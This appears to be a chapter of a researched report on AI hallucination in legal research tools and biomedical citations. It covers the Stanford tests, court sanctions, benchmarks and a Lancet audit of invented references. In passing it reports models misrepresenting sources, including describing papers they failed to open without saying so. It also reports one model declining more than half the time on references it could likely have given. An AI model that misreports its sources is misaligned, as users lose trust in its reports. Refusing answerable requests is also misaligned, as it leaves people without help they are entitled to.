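In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches for documents relevant to the question. The search may match keywords, or it may compare embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The system then gives the model the few documents closest to the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

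If a lawyer asks for the year, volume or page number of a little-known decision, the system looks up the case and the model only has to copy the answer. Retrieval should therefore remove most of what causes models to invent citations.

It does much less to ensure that the answer is right. The search has to find a relevant document, the document has to state the law that applies in the right court today, and the model has to read it correctly. If each of these happened 90% of the time, independently of the others, the share of sound answers would be

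0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

The other 27% would be unsound even if every cited case were real. These numbers are illustrative, but each kind of failure occurred in the tests.

### The opinions of Judge Wilgarten

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool described *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal trial court in Virginia, as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions.

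The search failed first. The database had no opinions by Wilgarten, so the system returned a document that resembled the question. The researchers think it retrieved this order because the plaintiff's name is William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in only about 900 words.

The model then based its answer on the wrong document. It credited the opinion to Wilgarten, but its next sentence suggested that a Judge Ellis had written it. Judge Brinkema actually wrote the opinion, which dealt with an earlier decision by Ellis. The opinion also isn't notable, since the court never published it and only one decision outside the same litigation has cited it.

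*Luther v. Locke* is a real case, so the citation would pass an existence check. Checking whether the order supports the answer might also be confusing, because the order does concern the appeal the answer describes. An honest answer would have been that the tool could find no judge of that name.

Searches also failed on questions about real law. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact by people accused of crimes, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal crash, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which a lawyer would have recognized before searching.

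### Overruled cases and misread ones

Legal databases keep overruled cases, and the text of an overruled case can match a question as well as the text of a valid one. In one answer about when police may search a car for a driver's identification, Lexis+ AI relied on a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, even though *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* An automatic check on whether *Lopez* is still good law would miss this error, because *Lopez* is still valid.

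Lexis+ AI made a similar error on a question about abortion law. It gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which discusses *Casey* and has not been overturned. LexisNexis's own case-status symbol for *Reynolds* was positive.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes a statement first, then adds citations, and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard leaves the claim in place and removes the reader's easiest way to discover that it is wrong.

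The model can also misstate the content of a suitable document. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not thereby got back part of the loan money. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite as the holding. In another answer, it credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. The tool also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

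### How the Stanford test worked

Magesh and colleagues published their study as a preprint in May 2024 and in a journal in 2025. They assembled 202 questions, taking 40 word for word from existing sets and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly before the evaluation, so that they couldn't later choose the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions fall into four groups:

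- 80 general research questions, including bar exam problems and questions about legal doctrines
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the court or the date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

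The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. GPT-4 had no search. They instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so that its answers would be comparable to those of the legal tools. Discouraging hedging probably made GPT-4 guess more.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first judged whether it was correct. If it was, they judged whether it was grounded, meaning that its main claims cited sources that really supported them. The paper illustrates the scheme with a question about whether the Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

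| Possible answer | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

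A hallucination is therefore any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. This covers much more than fabricated citations, and one false statement is enough for a long, otherwise good answer to count as a hallucination. The scheme was lenient about completeness, since an accurate answer to only part of the question still counted as correct.

To test the grading, a fourth person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades. The two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of the answers (kappa 0.77). This is good agreement for legal judgments, but well below the 0.98 or more that Agrawal and colleagues reported for checking whether a paper title exists.

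### The results

The last column of this table leaves out incomplete answers and divides the hallucinated ones by the rest.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The paper also gives the accuracy of the two Thomson Reuters tools as 41% and 19%, but these differ too little from its other figures to matter. With 202 questions, sampling error is about five to seven percentage points either way, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is very unlikely to be due to chance.

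GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, in more than a third of its answers. But it also answered more of the questions than the two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's and Ask Practical Law AI. Among direct answers, Lexis+ AI was still clearly more reliable than GPT-4, but the other two were not significantly more reliable. Retrieval therefore helped, but much of the apparent improvement in the Thomson Reuters tools came from answering less often.

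None of these figures measures how often the tools invented cases, and the paper doesn't report that rate. Of the 20 hallucinated answers the researchers print as examples, none was included for citing a nonexistent case, and only one involves an invented source, a paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The examples aren't a random sample, but they fit the researchers' account of what went wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and the use of inapplicable law contributed to 38%. For Westlaw, the main cause was faulty reasoning about the retrieved documents, which contributed to 61%. An answer could have several causes. These shares are estimates because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages it gave the model.

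Westlaw's errors are more troubling for honesty. A tool that found *Robers* and reported the opposite of its holding probably had the correct answer in the text it retrieved, unlike a tool that never found the right case. But careless reading could also explain the error, and the study offers no evidence that the model internally represented its summary as false.

The tools rarely agreed with a user's mistake. Doing so contributed to 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 3% of Ask Practical Law AI's and none of Westlaw's. The tools did better on false premises than on any other group of questions. The grading helped slightly, because a refusal on these questions counted as correct if it mentioned that no relevant source had been found. On a question from another group, Lexis+ AI identified an amendment Congress had made to the law since the dispute behind the question, and cited the new text.

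### Long answers and refusals

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports this length as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate, because a longer answer contains more statements that could be false.

A rough calculation suggests that it is only part of the reason. Suppose that every stretch of text has the same chance of containing an error, and that Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's. Its rate of 21% would become

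1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 31%

Westlaw's rate was 44%, so answer length accounts for a little under half of the gap. Ask Practical Law AI gave the shortest answers, but its rate was about the same as Westlaw's when incomplete answers are excluded.

A lawyer who has to verify every sentence will spend more time on Westlaw's longer answers than on the other tools' answers, even if the error rate per sentence is the same.

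Refusals lower a tool's hallucination rate when the rate is calculated over all questions. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62%. It searches only a library of guides and checklists written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and many of the questions concerned cases and statutes outside that library. It was right to decline those questions, but nearly half of the answers it did give were hallucinated.

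### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released on 23 May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and not Westlaw's main research tool. Critics said that this compared different kinds of products, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The preprint had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive, Mike Dahn, as saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Dahn was describing the Westlaw tool, which the researchers hadn't tested. His claim was also narrower than the one the study tested, because he went on to explain that the company rarely saw a made-up case name or statute.

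In one of the preprint's examples, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She had in fact joined the majority. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the tool's answer attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, a law firm's head of knowledge services, put the same question to Westlaw's tool and got the correct answer that she hadn't dissented.

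Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. In a post also called *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters said it had pointed the researchers to the right product and provided access in the days before publication. According to the journal article, access came after the first release. By either account, the company gave the researchers access only after they had finished testing the other tools.

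The researchers added Westlaw's tool within about a week, and it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of the product that critics had called the wrong one to test. The original choice of product had been unfair to Thomson Reuters in understating how many questions the company's best tool could answer, but it had not exaggerated the hallucination rate.

Dahn then responded for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found a higher error rate because it included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

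This is a reasonable objection, and Magesh and colleagues accept part of it. They made the questions hard on purpose and say that their rates are not estimates for all the questions lawyers ask, which only the vendors know. They wanted to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as the vendors implied in their marketing, and difficult questions are appropriate for that test.

But unusual questions can't explain all of the difference between 42% and 90%, because hallucination rates were also high for the general research questions, which the researchers regard as the typical use of these tools. Part of the gap may come from grading, since a correct answer without a citation is incomplete under the Stanford scheme and might be accurate under the company's. The company's questions and grades would settle this, but Dahn gave only the overall figure.

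LexisNexis objected mainly to the researchers' definition of hallucination, which its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites was broader than the company's. He also said that the researchers had never contacted the company. In a statement to Legal Dive, he said that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate, and he defended its claim to provide "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Users can open the source of a linked citation. If a citation has no link, the tool could not validate it against the company's data.

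Magesh and colleagues reply that a link to a real document is a very low standard, because a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet it. They also mention a report that in early 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, which would mean the tool sometimes failed even by the narrow definition, at least in its unlinked citations.

A missing link is a useful warning that the software couldn't confirm the citation. But if a lawyer copies the answer into a brief as plain text, validated and unvalidated citations look the same.

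Pfeifer also said that a new version of Lexis+ AI, released in late April 2024, dealt with many of the problems. According to the journal article, its results don't cover that version. The study is well over two years old, and companies have since replaced both the tools and the models behind them, so its percentages are not a sound basis for choosing a product today.

### The Vals comparison

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran a newer test in July 2025. Its report, *VLAIR* (2025), compares three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Large law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the grade, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation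 for 10%.

All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers may have lost points partly because their shorter answers left out elements the graders were looking for. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. On sources, the legal products beat ChatGPT by six points on average. ChatGPT searched the open web by default, so a specialist database seems to have mattered more for finding good authority than for getting the law right.

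These scores can't be converted into hallucination rates. Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean one answer in five was false. An answer could score low on sources because it cited a weak authority, something irrelevant, or nothing.

In the report, ChatGPT and Midpage each failed to find what they needed in eight cases, and Alexi did in two. Each time, the response acknowledged or explained the gap. ChatGPT often added an answer from memory after stating that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law. A user who reads that warning knows to check the answer, which is better than getting a confident answer based on *Luther v. Locke*.

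All the market leaders are absent from Vals's legal research report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, had covered Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel on other legal tasks. Vals allows companies to withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. A company is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores probably overstate the industry's performance. Vals also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

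### Specialist tools in court

Court rulings provide some evidence about the products that Vals couldn't report on. The clearest is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on 3 April 2026. Steven Howe, John Farris's appointed lawyer in a criminal appeal, had filed a brief as a file named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform that Thomson Reuters offers with Westlaw. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges wrote that the file name first made them suspect AI had written the brief.

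They then found three problematic citations. One attributed a quotation about "mere presence" at an offence to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. Another cited a Sixth Circuit decision as reversing a heavier sentence on similar facts. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* describes the errors as inaccurate quotations and misrepresented holdings. Like most of the Stanford examples, these were errors about what real sources say.

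Howe admitted using AI. He had told a staff member to upload court documents to CoCounsel and have it generate a first draft, and he had repeated the process for the reply brief. EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* quotes him explaining that he had not used the program "in this way" for an appeals court before. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. The summary also lists possible discipline among the issues.

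The evidence linking this case to CoCounsel is unusually strong, because both the file name and the lawyer's admission point to the tool. The case is weaker evidence about retrieval, because Howe used CoCounsel to draft a whole brief from uploaded documents rather than to answer a research question, and a drafting feature may write sentences that no search result supports.

Two rulings from California on 28 April 2026 also involve specialist products, according to Charlotin's database. The entry for *Hill v. Workday* lists CoCounsel as the tool, with one fabricated case and one misrepresented case. The judge fined the lawyer $1,001 and ordered four hours of training. The entry for *Chaney v. Transdev* lists Protégé, LexisNexis's AI assistant. These attributions are weaker evidence than *Farris*, because the entries record the tool's name but not how the lawyer used it. A lawyer who uses both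 CoCounsel and ChatGPT could easily blame the wrong one, and has some reason to name the more respectable product.

In a Pennsylvania case in January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney punished two lawyers over at least eight invented citations, as Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) says the citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". If that is accurate, a specialist tool invented eight cases in a single motion, which would be a much worse failure than any of the Stanford examples. But the quoted description doesn't name the tool, so nobody can use it to compare tools.

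These cases are strong evidence that lawyers still need to check citations when they use a paid legal product. They can't show how often such products fail, for the same reason that the database can't show how often ChatGPT fabricates citations.

### Real references, unsupported claims

General-purpose chatbots can now search the web too, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measures how web search affects their errors. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from the Stanford set. Each conversation had three rounds, with another model asking a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The instructions required a citation for every factual claim.

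An automated judge then extracted up to five claims from each answer and searched for the cited sources. It downloaded full texts, including PDFs, and checked each claim's reference and content. The reference failed if the source didn't exist or any detail of the citation was wrong. The content failed if the source didn't fully support the claim. Either failure made the claim a hallucination. On a sample of more than 120 claims about research papers, the judge agreed with two human graders on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content.

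Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average rate across the four subjects, 30.2% with web search, compared with 60.0% without. Web search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in "thinking" mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. In three of the subjects, the rate is the share of claims that failed, not of answers or conversations, so the chance that a long conversation contains at least one bad claim would be much higher than 30%. The judge was also strict, and failed any claim that a source supported only in part and any citation with one wrong detail.

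For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Failed reference | Unsupported content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models, but it substantially reduced the other errors only for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that cited a real source correctly but weren't supported by it (the last column minus the first) fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Checking only whether references exist would have shown a large improvement in GPT-5.2, but would not have detected that nearly half of its claims still cited a real paper that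 didn't support them.

Part of the explanation is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model could confirm a paper's title and authors from a search result and then describe its contents from memory or guesswork. Claude also cited encyclopedic pages more often, and these are easier to open and read. If a model describes a paper it has just failed to open and doesn't mention the failure, that seems closer to dishonesty than an ordinary slip of memory, since the failed attempt is part of the conversation.

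Search helped both models much less on the legal questions than on the research and medical ones. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on the legal questions fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. That increase is too small to mean much, because GPT-5.2's rate without search ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% across its low, medium and high reasoning settings. One possible reason search helped less with law is that the models had to cite exact pages, and free copies of court opinions often lack page numbers. The judge also worked from the open web, so it would have had the same trouble confirming the pages cited.

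Hallucination rates rose as conversations went on in every subject except programming. In the research conversations, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again later. The Stanford researchers started a new conversation for every question, so their rates don't include errors carried over from earlier answers.

The newest models in the benchmark date from December 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Rates were already falling quickly, from an average of 71.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 four months later, both without search or extended reasoning. Current models would probably do better, though unsupported content may not have fallen as fast as failed references.

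In another experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure paper appears just enough in the training data to encourage a guess, while an invented one doesn't appear at all. Retrieval could make models less likely to decline. Without search, a model might have declined to answer a question about Judge Wilgarten because his name was unfamiliar, but Lexis+ AI's search supplied a real court order that appeared to be about him.

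## How often are biomedical references invented?

In 2026, Topaz and colleagues asked language models to supply medical references from memory, and the models invented them more than half the time. In published medical papers, the same group found that about one in every 24,000 references it checked was invented. The published rate also depends on how often authors ask models for references, and on how many invented ones they and their editors catch before publication.

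### Early tests

The first studies tested ChatGPT within months of its release. For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers. Of the 115 references, 47% did not exist, 46% were real papers with wrong details, and 7% were accurate. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references in its short literature reviews and GPT-4 invented 18%, though few of the 42 topics were medical.

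Walters and Wilder list five medical studies of early ChatGPT versions, with fabrication rates from 17% to 69%. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) gave three models the inclusion criteria of published reviews on shoulder injuries and asked for matching studies. They reported hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4, 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. They counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so some of those references could have been real papers with incorrect details.

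### Filling in a missing reference

For the 26-model study, Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published papers in ten biomedical fields and removed one reference from each. They asked each model for the missing title, authors, journal and year, along with a PubMed number or DOI. The models came from eight developers, and the oldest dated from March 2023 and the newest from May 2026. None could search the web. Two versions of the prompt and repeated runs produced 24,518 usable responses, which the researchers sorted into four groups:

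| Outcome | What the model gave | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title of a real paper, and at least one identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title of a real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | A title that matches no paper in four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference | 1.7% |

The test was lenient in that a model didn't have to name the paper the researchers had removed. Any real paper counted, even an irrelevant one.

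In another respect it was hard, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself a fabrication that the researchers had found in print. Some of those passages may make claims that no real paper supports, which would leave a model no correct reference to find. But people do make requests like this. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that invented references arise when an author asserts a fact and then asks an AI tool for a citation.

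Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model that didn't produce a single verifiable reference. Whenever a developer had models of different sizes in the test, the smallest did worst. For example, Llama 4 Scout gave verifiable references in 2.2% of responses, compared with 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Whether a model's weights were open mattered less. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, fabricated references 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

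The overall figure of 55.4% therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and it would have been lower with fewer small models. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Part of this large improvement may come from training data that extends to later years, which would help with recent papers. Stronger models have come out since the test, so the rate for today's best models is probably lower still.

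### Real papers with invented authors

Topaz and colleagues also applied a stricter standard. A reference was correct in every field only if it was verifiable and its journal, year and listed authors all matched the record of the paper it named. Only 48.3% of the verifiable references passed, so the share of all responses that were correct in every field was

0.309 × 0.483 ≈ 14.9%

The models released in 2026 reached 31.8%.

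Most of the errors were in the author lists. Among verifiable references, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the authors were right only 51.7%. The model typically gave the correct first author and made up the others.

Two Anthropic models show how much this can matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is included for comparison.

| Model | Verifiable references | Authors correct, among verifiable references | Correct in every field, among all responses |
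|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 look equally good on a check of whether cited papers exist. But when Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper, it usually credited at least one person who had not written it.

The scoring rule may explain some of the gap. A reference passed if it gave the first author correctly and then "et al.", but if it listed six names, all six had to be right and in order. A model that gets each name right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Opus 4.6 might therefore have scored better partly by listing fewer names.

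The same rule makes the invented co-authors more interesting as evidence about honesty. A model that knew only the first author could have written "et al." without losing anything. But the prompt asked for a complete reference, which would have encouraged the models to name more authors.

How often a model gets the authors wrong also depends on the task. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health. Among 141 real references, the author list had errors in 14.9% and the DOI was wrong in 36.2%. Topaz and colleagues found that GPT-4o got the authors right in only 29.8% of its verifiable references. A model writing its own review can stick to familiar papers, which is harder when someone else's passage determines the subject. The two studies may also have judged author lists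 differently.

### What Opus 4.8 gained by declining

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate mainly because it declined more than half the time. Among its answers alone, the rate was 21.3%.

Declining is honest when a model doesn't know a suitable paper, but Opus 4.8 doesn't seem to have declined mainly in those cases. If it had, its remaining answers should have been much more reliable than those of a similar model that answered almost everything. Opus 4.6 declined less than 3% of the time, and at most 22.4% of its responses were fabricated, because the other 77.6% were verifiable. That is about the same as the fabrication rate among the answers Opus 4.8 gave.

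So Opus 4.8 probably withheld many references it could have given correctly. This inference is rough because the two models may not know the same papers and the researchers did not test every model equally often on every passage. Still, the lower fabrication rate seems to reflect more caution overall, with little sign that the model was especially cautious about references it would have gotten wrong.

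Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined often, at 14.9%. The remaining 24 models almost always gave a reference.

### Letting the model choose the papers

Models tend to fabricate less often when they can choose which papers to cite. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, the neurocritical care study, asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics, with web search switched off and instructions not to invent anything. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

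These rates varied widely by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on severe pressure inside the skull, but nine of ten on a complication of bleeding around the brain. With only ten topics, one or two can greatly change a model's average. Once the researchers accounted for this, the difference between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 was no longer statistically significant.

Models also seem to invent more references on subjects that less has been written about. Naser reports that in the mental health study, GPT-4o invented about 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on lesser-known disorders. All ten models that Naser tested did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational papers. The neurocritical care prompts asked for papers from 2020 or later, so they were harder than requests for classic studies would have been.

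### ChatGPT with web search

Most people who ask a chatbot for medical references today use a product that can search the web. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested such a product under ordinary conditions. They turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five people each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 from their own paid accounts. ChatGPT could search the web when its software triggered a search, but the researchers did not record when this happened.

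Of the 2,736 references, 7.13% were fabricated. This figure may be a little too high, because the researchers also counted references as fabricated if they were to real studies that PubMed doesn't index. But only 49.34% of the references were correct in all seven details they checked, and only 28 of the 350 responses contained no errors.

Eight percent of responses were free of errors. If errors had fallen at random across responses, only about 1% would have been, because half the references were wrong and there were about eight per response. Some responses were therefore much more accurate than others, possibly because ChatGPT searched for some questions and answered others from memory, but the study can't confirm this.

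A specialised tool did better in a smaller test. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that searches the medical literature. With so few references, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 6%. The reviewers classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no fabrications, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned clinical guidelines too vaguely for a reader to look up.

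### The *Lancet* audit

In May 2026, Topaz and four co-authors published a letter in *The Lancet* on invented references in published papers. They audited nearly 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

The papers contained about 126 million references. According to CIDRAP, a program used each reference's identifier to fetch a record from PubMed or Crossref, then compared that record with the reference as printed. Mismatched references went through a series of filters to remove false alarms. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the researchers used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. They then searched four indexes for the remaining titles, recording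 an incorrect identifier if a title appeared in any of them and a fabrication if it appeared in none.

The method only works on references that have an identifier, so the researchers left out about 28 million and checked the other 97.1 million. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 at the start of 2026. CIDRAP also gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. One paper in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so the higher figure must be the number of fabricated references, an average of about 1.6 per affected paper.

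Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were fabricated. Each fabricated one fitted the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as its authors.

### The base-rate problem

Real references outnumber invented ones so heavily in this material that a very accurate checker would still give a useless count. Suppose a checker wrongly flagged one real reference in 1,000. Among 97.1 million references, that would produce about 97,000 false alarms. If the checker also caught all 4,046 fabrications, the share of its flags that were right would be

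4,046 / (4,046 + 97,100) ≈ 4%

The researchers report a precision of 91% for their process, so about 364 of the 4,046 references it flagged were probably not fabricated. That precision implies that the process wrongly flagged only about one real reference in 267,000.

Ordinary checking software is far less accurate than this. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, of which 71 were real and correct. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of those 71. Even the lowest error rate, 28%, would have produced 27 million false alarms in the *Lancet* audit. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the tools often had to extract references from PDF files, while the audit used references already divided into fields.

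Even a person searching for references can easily mistake a real one for an invented one. One reader commented at Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* letter's web page links its ten references to Google Scholar, and that two of the links returned no results.

The count therefore depends almost entirely on the filters and searches that came after the first comparison, which makes the main expert criticism of the audit important. Ella Flemyng, who is responsible for research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but that considerable details of the methods were missing. A short letter has little room for those details, but outsiders can't judge how the process achieved such a low error rate without them.

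The validation also measured only precision. As Practical Neurology notes, it did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that the process caught. Filters strict enough to remove nearly every false alarm may also have removed many real fabrications.

The increase over time is more certain than the total. If the process wrongly flagged real references at a steady rate, those errors would raise each year's figure by about the same amount. Even if every case from 2023 was a false alarm, subtracting the 2023 rate from the 2026 rate would still leave about 33 affected papers per 10,000.

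Wrongly flagging real references has little effect on the results of tests of models, because fabricated references are so common in them. In the 26-model study, the models gave 10,529 titles of real papers and 13,580 fabricated titles. A checker that wrongly flagged one real title in 1,000 would have added about 11 cases to the 13,580.

### A second audit, with a much higher estimate

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which counts unmatched references above the pre-chatbot level, also covers PubMed Central. It estimates that 0.27% of references there were hallucinated in August 2025, or about 8,140. That is twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years.

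The papers in that study's PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 51.3 per 10,000, about 27 times lower.

The references that the *Lancet* audit left out could explain much of the gap. An invented paper has no identifier, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Models often don't supply one. In the neurocritical care study, 54.1% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the others. The excluded references would account for the whole gap if about 1.2% of them were fabricated, which seems possible.

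The higher estimate could also be too high. The researchers treated any rise in unmatched references as hallucination, which would include real works that became harder to match, for instance if authors began citing more papers too new for the indexes. They consider the estimate a likely minimum, however, because they ignored references with a real title and false details. Their method doesn't identify individual fabrications, so it can't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. The *Lancet* count does identify individual fabrications and is best treated as a minimum.

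### Chatbots and paper mills

Neither audit shows where a particular reference came from. The *Lancet* team mentions careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent papers to people who need publications. According to CIDRAP, the researchers found some patterns that suggest paper mills. For example, the same two core authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

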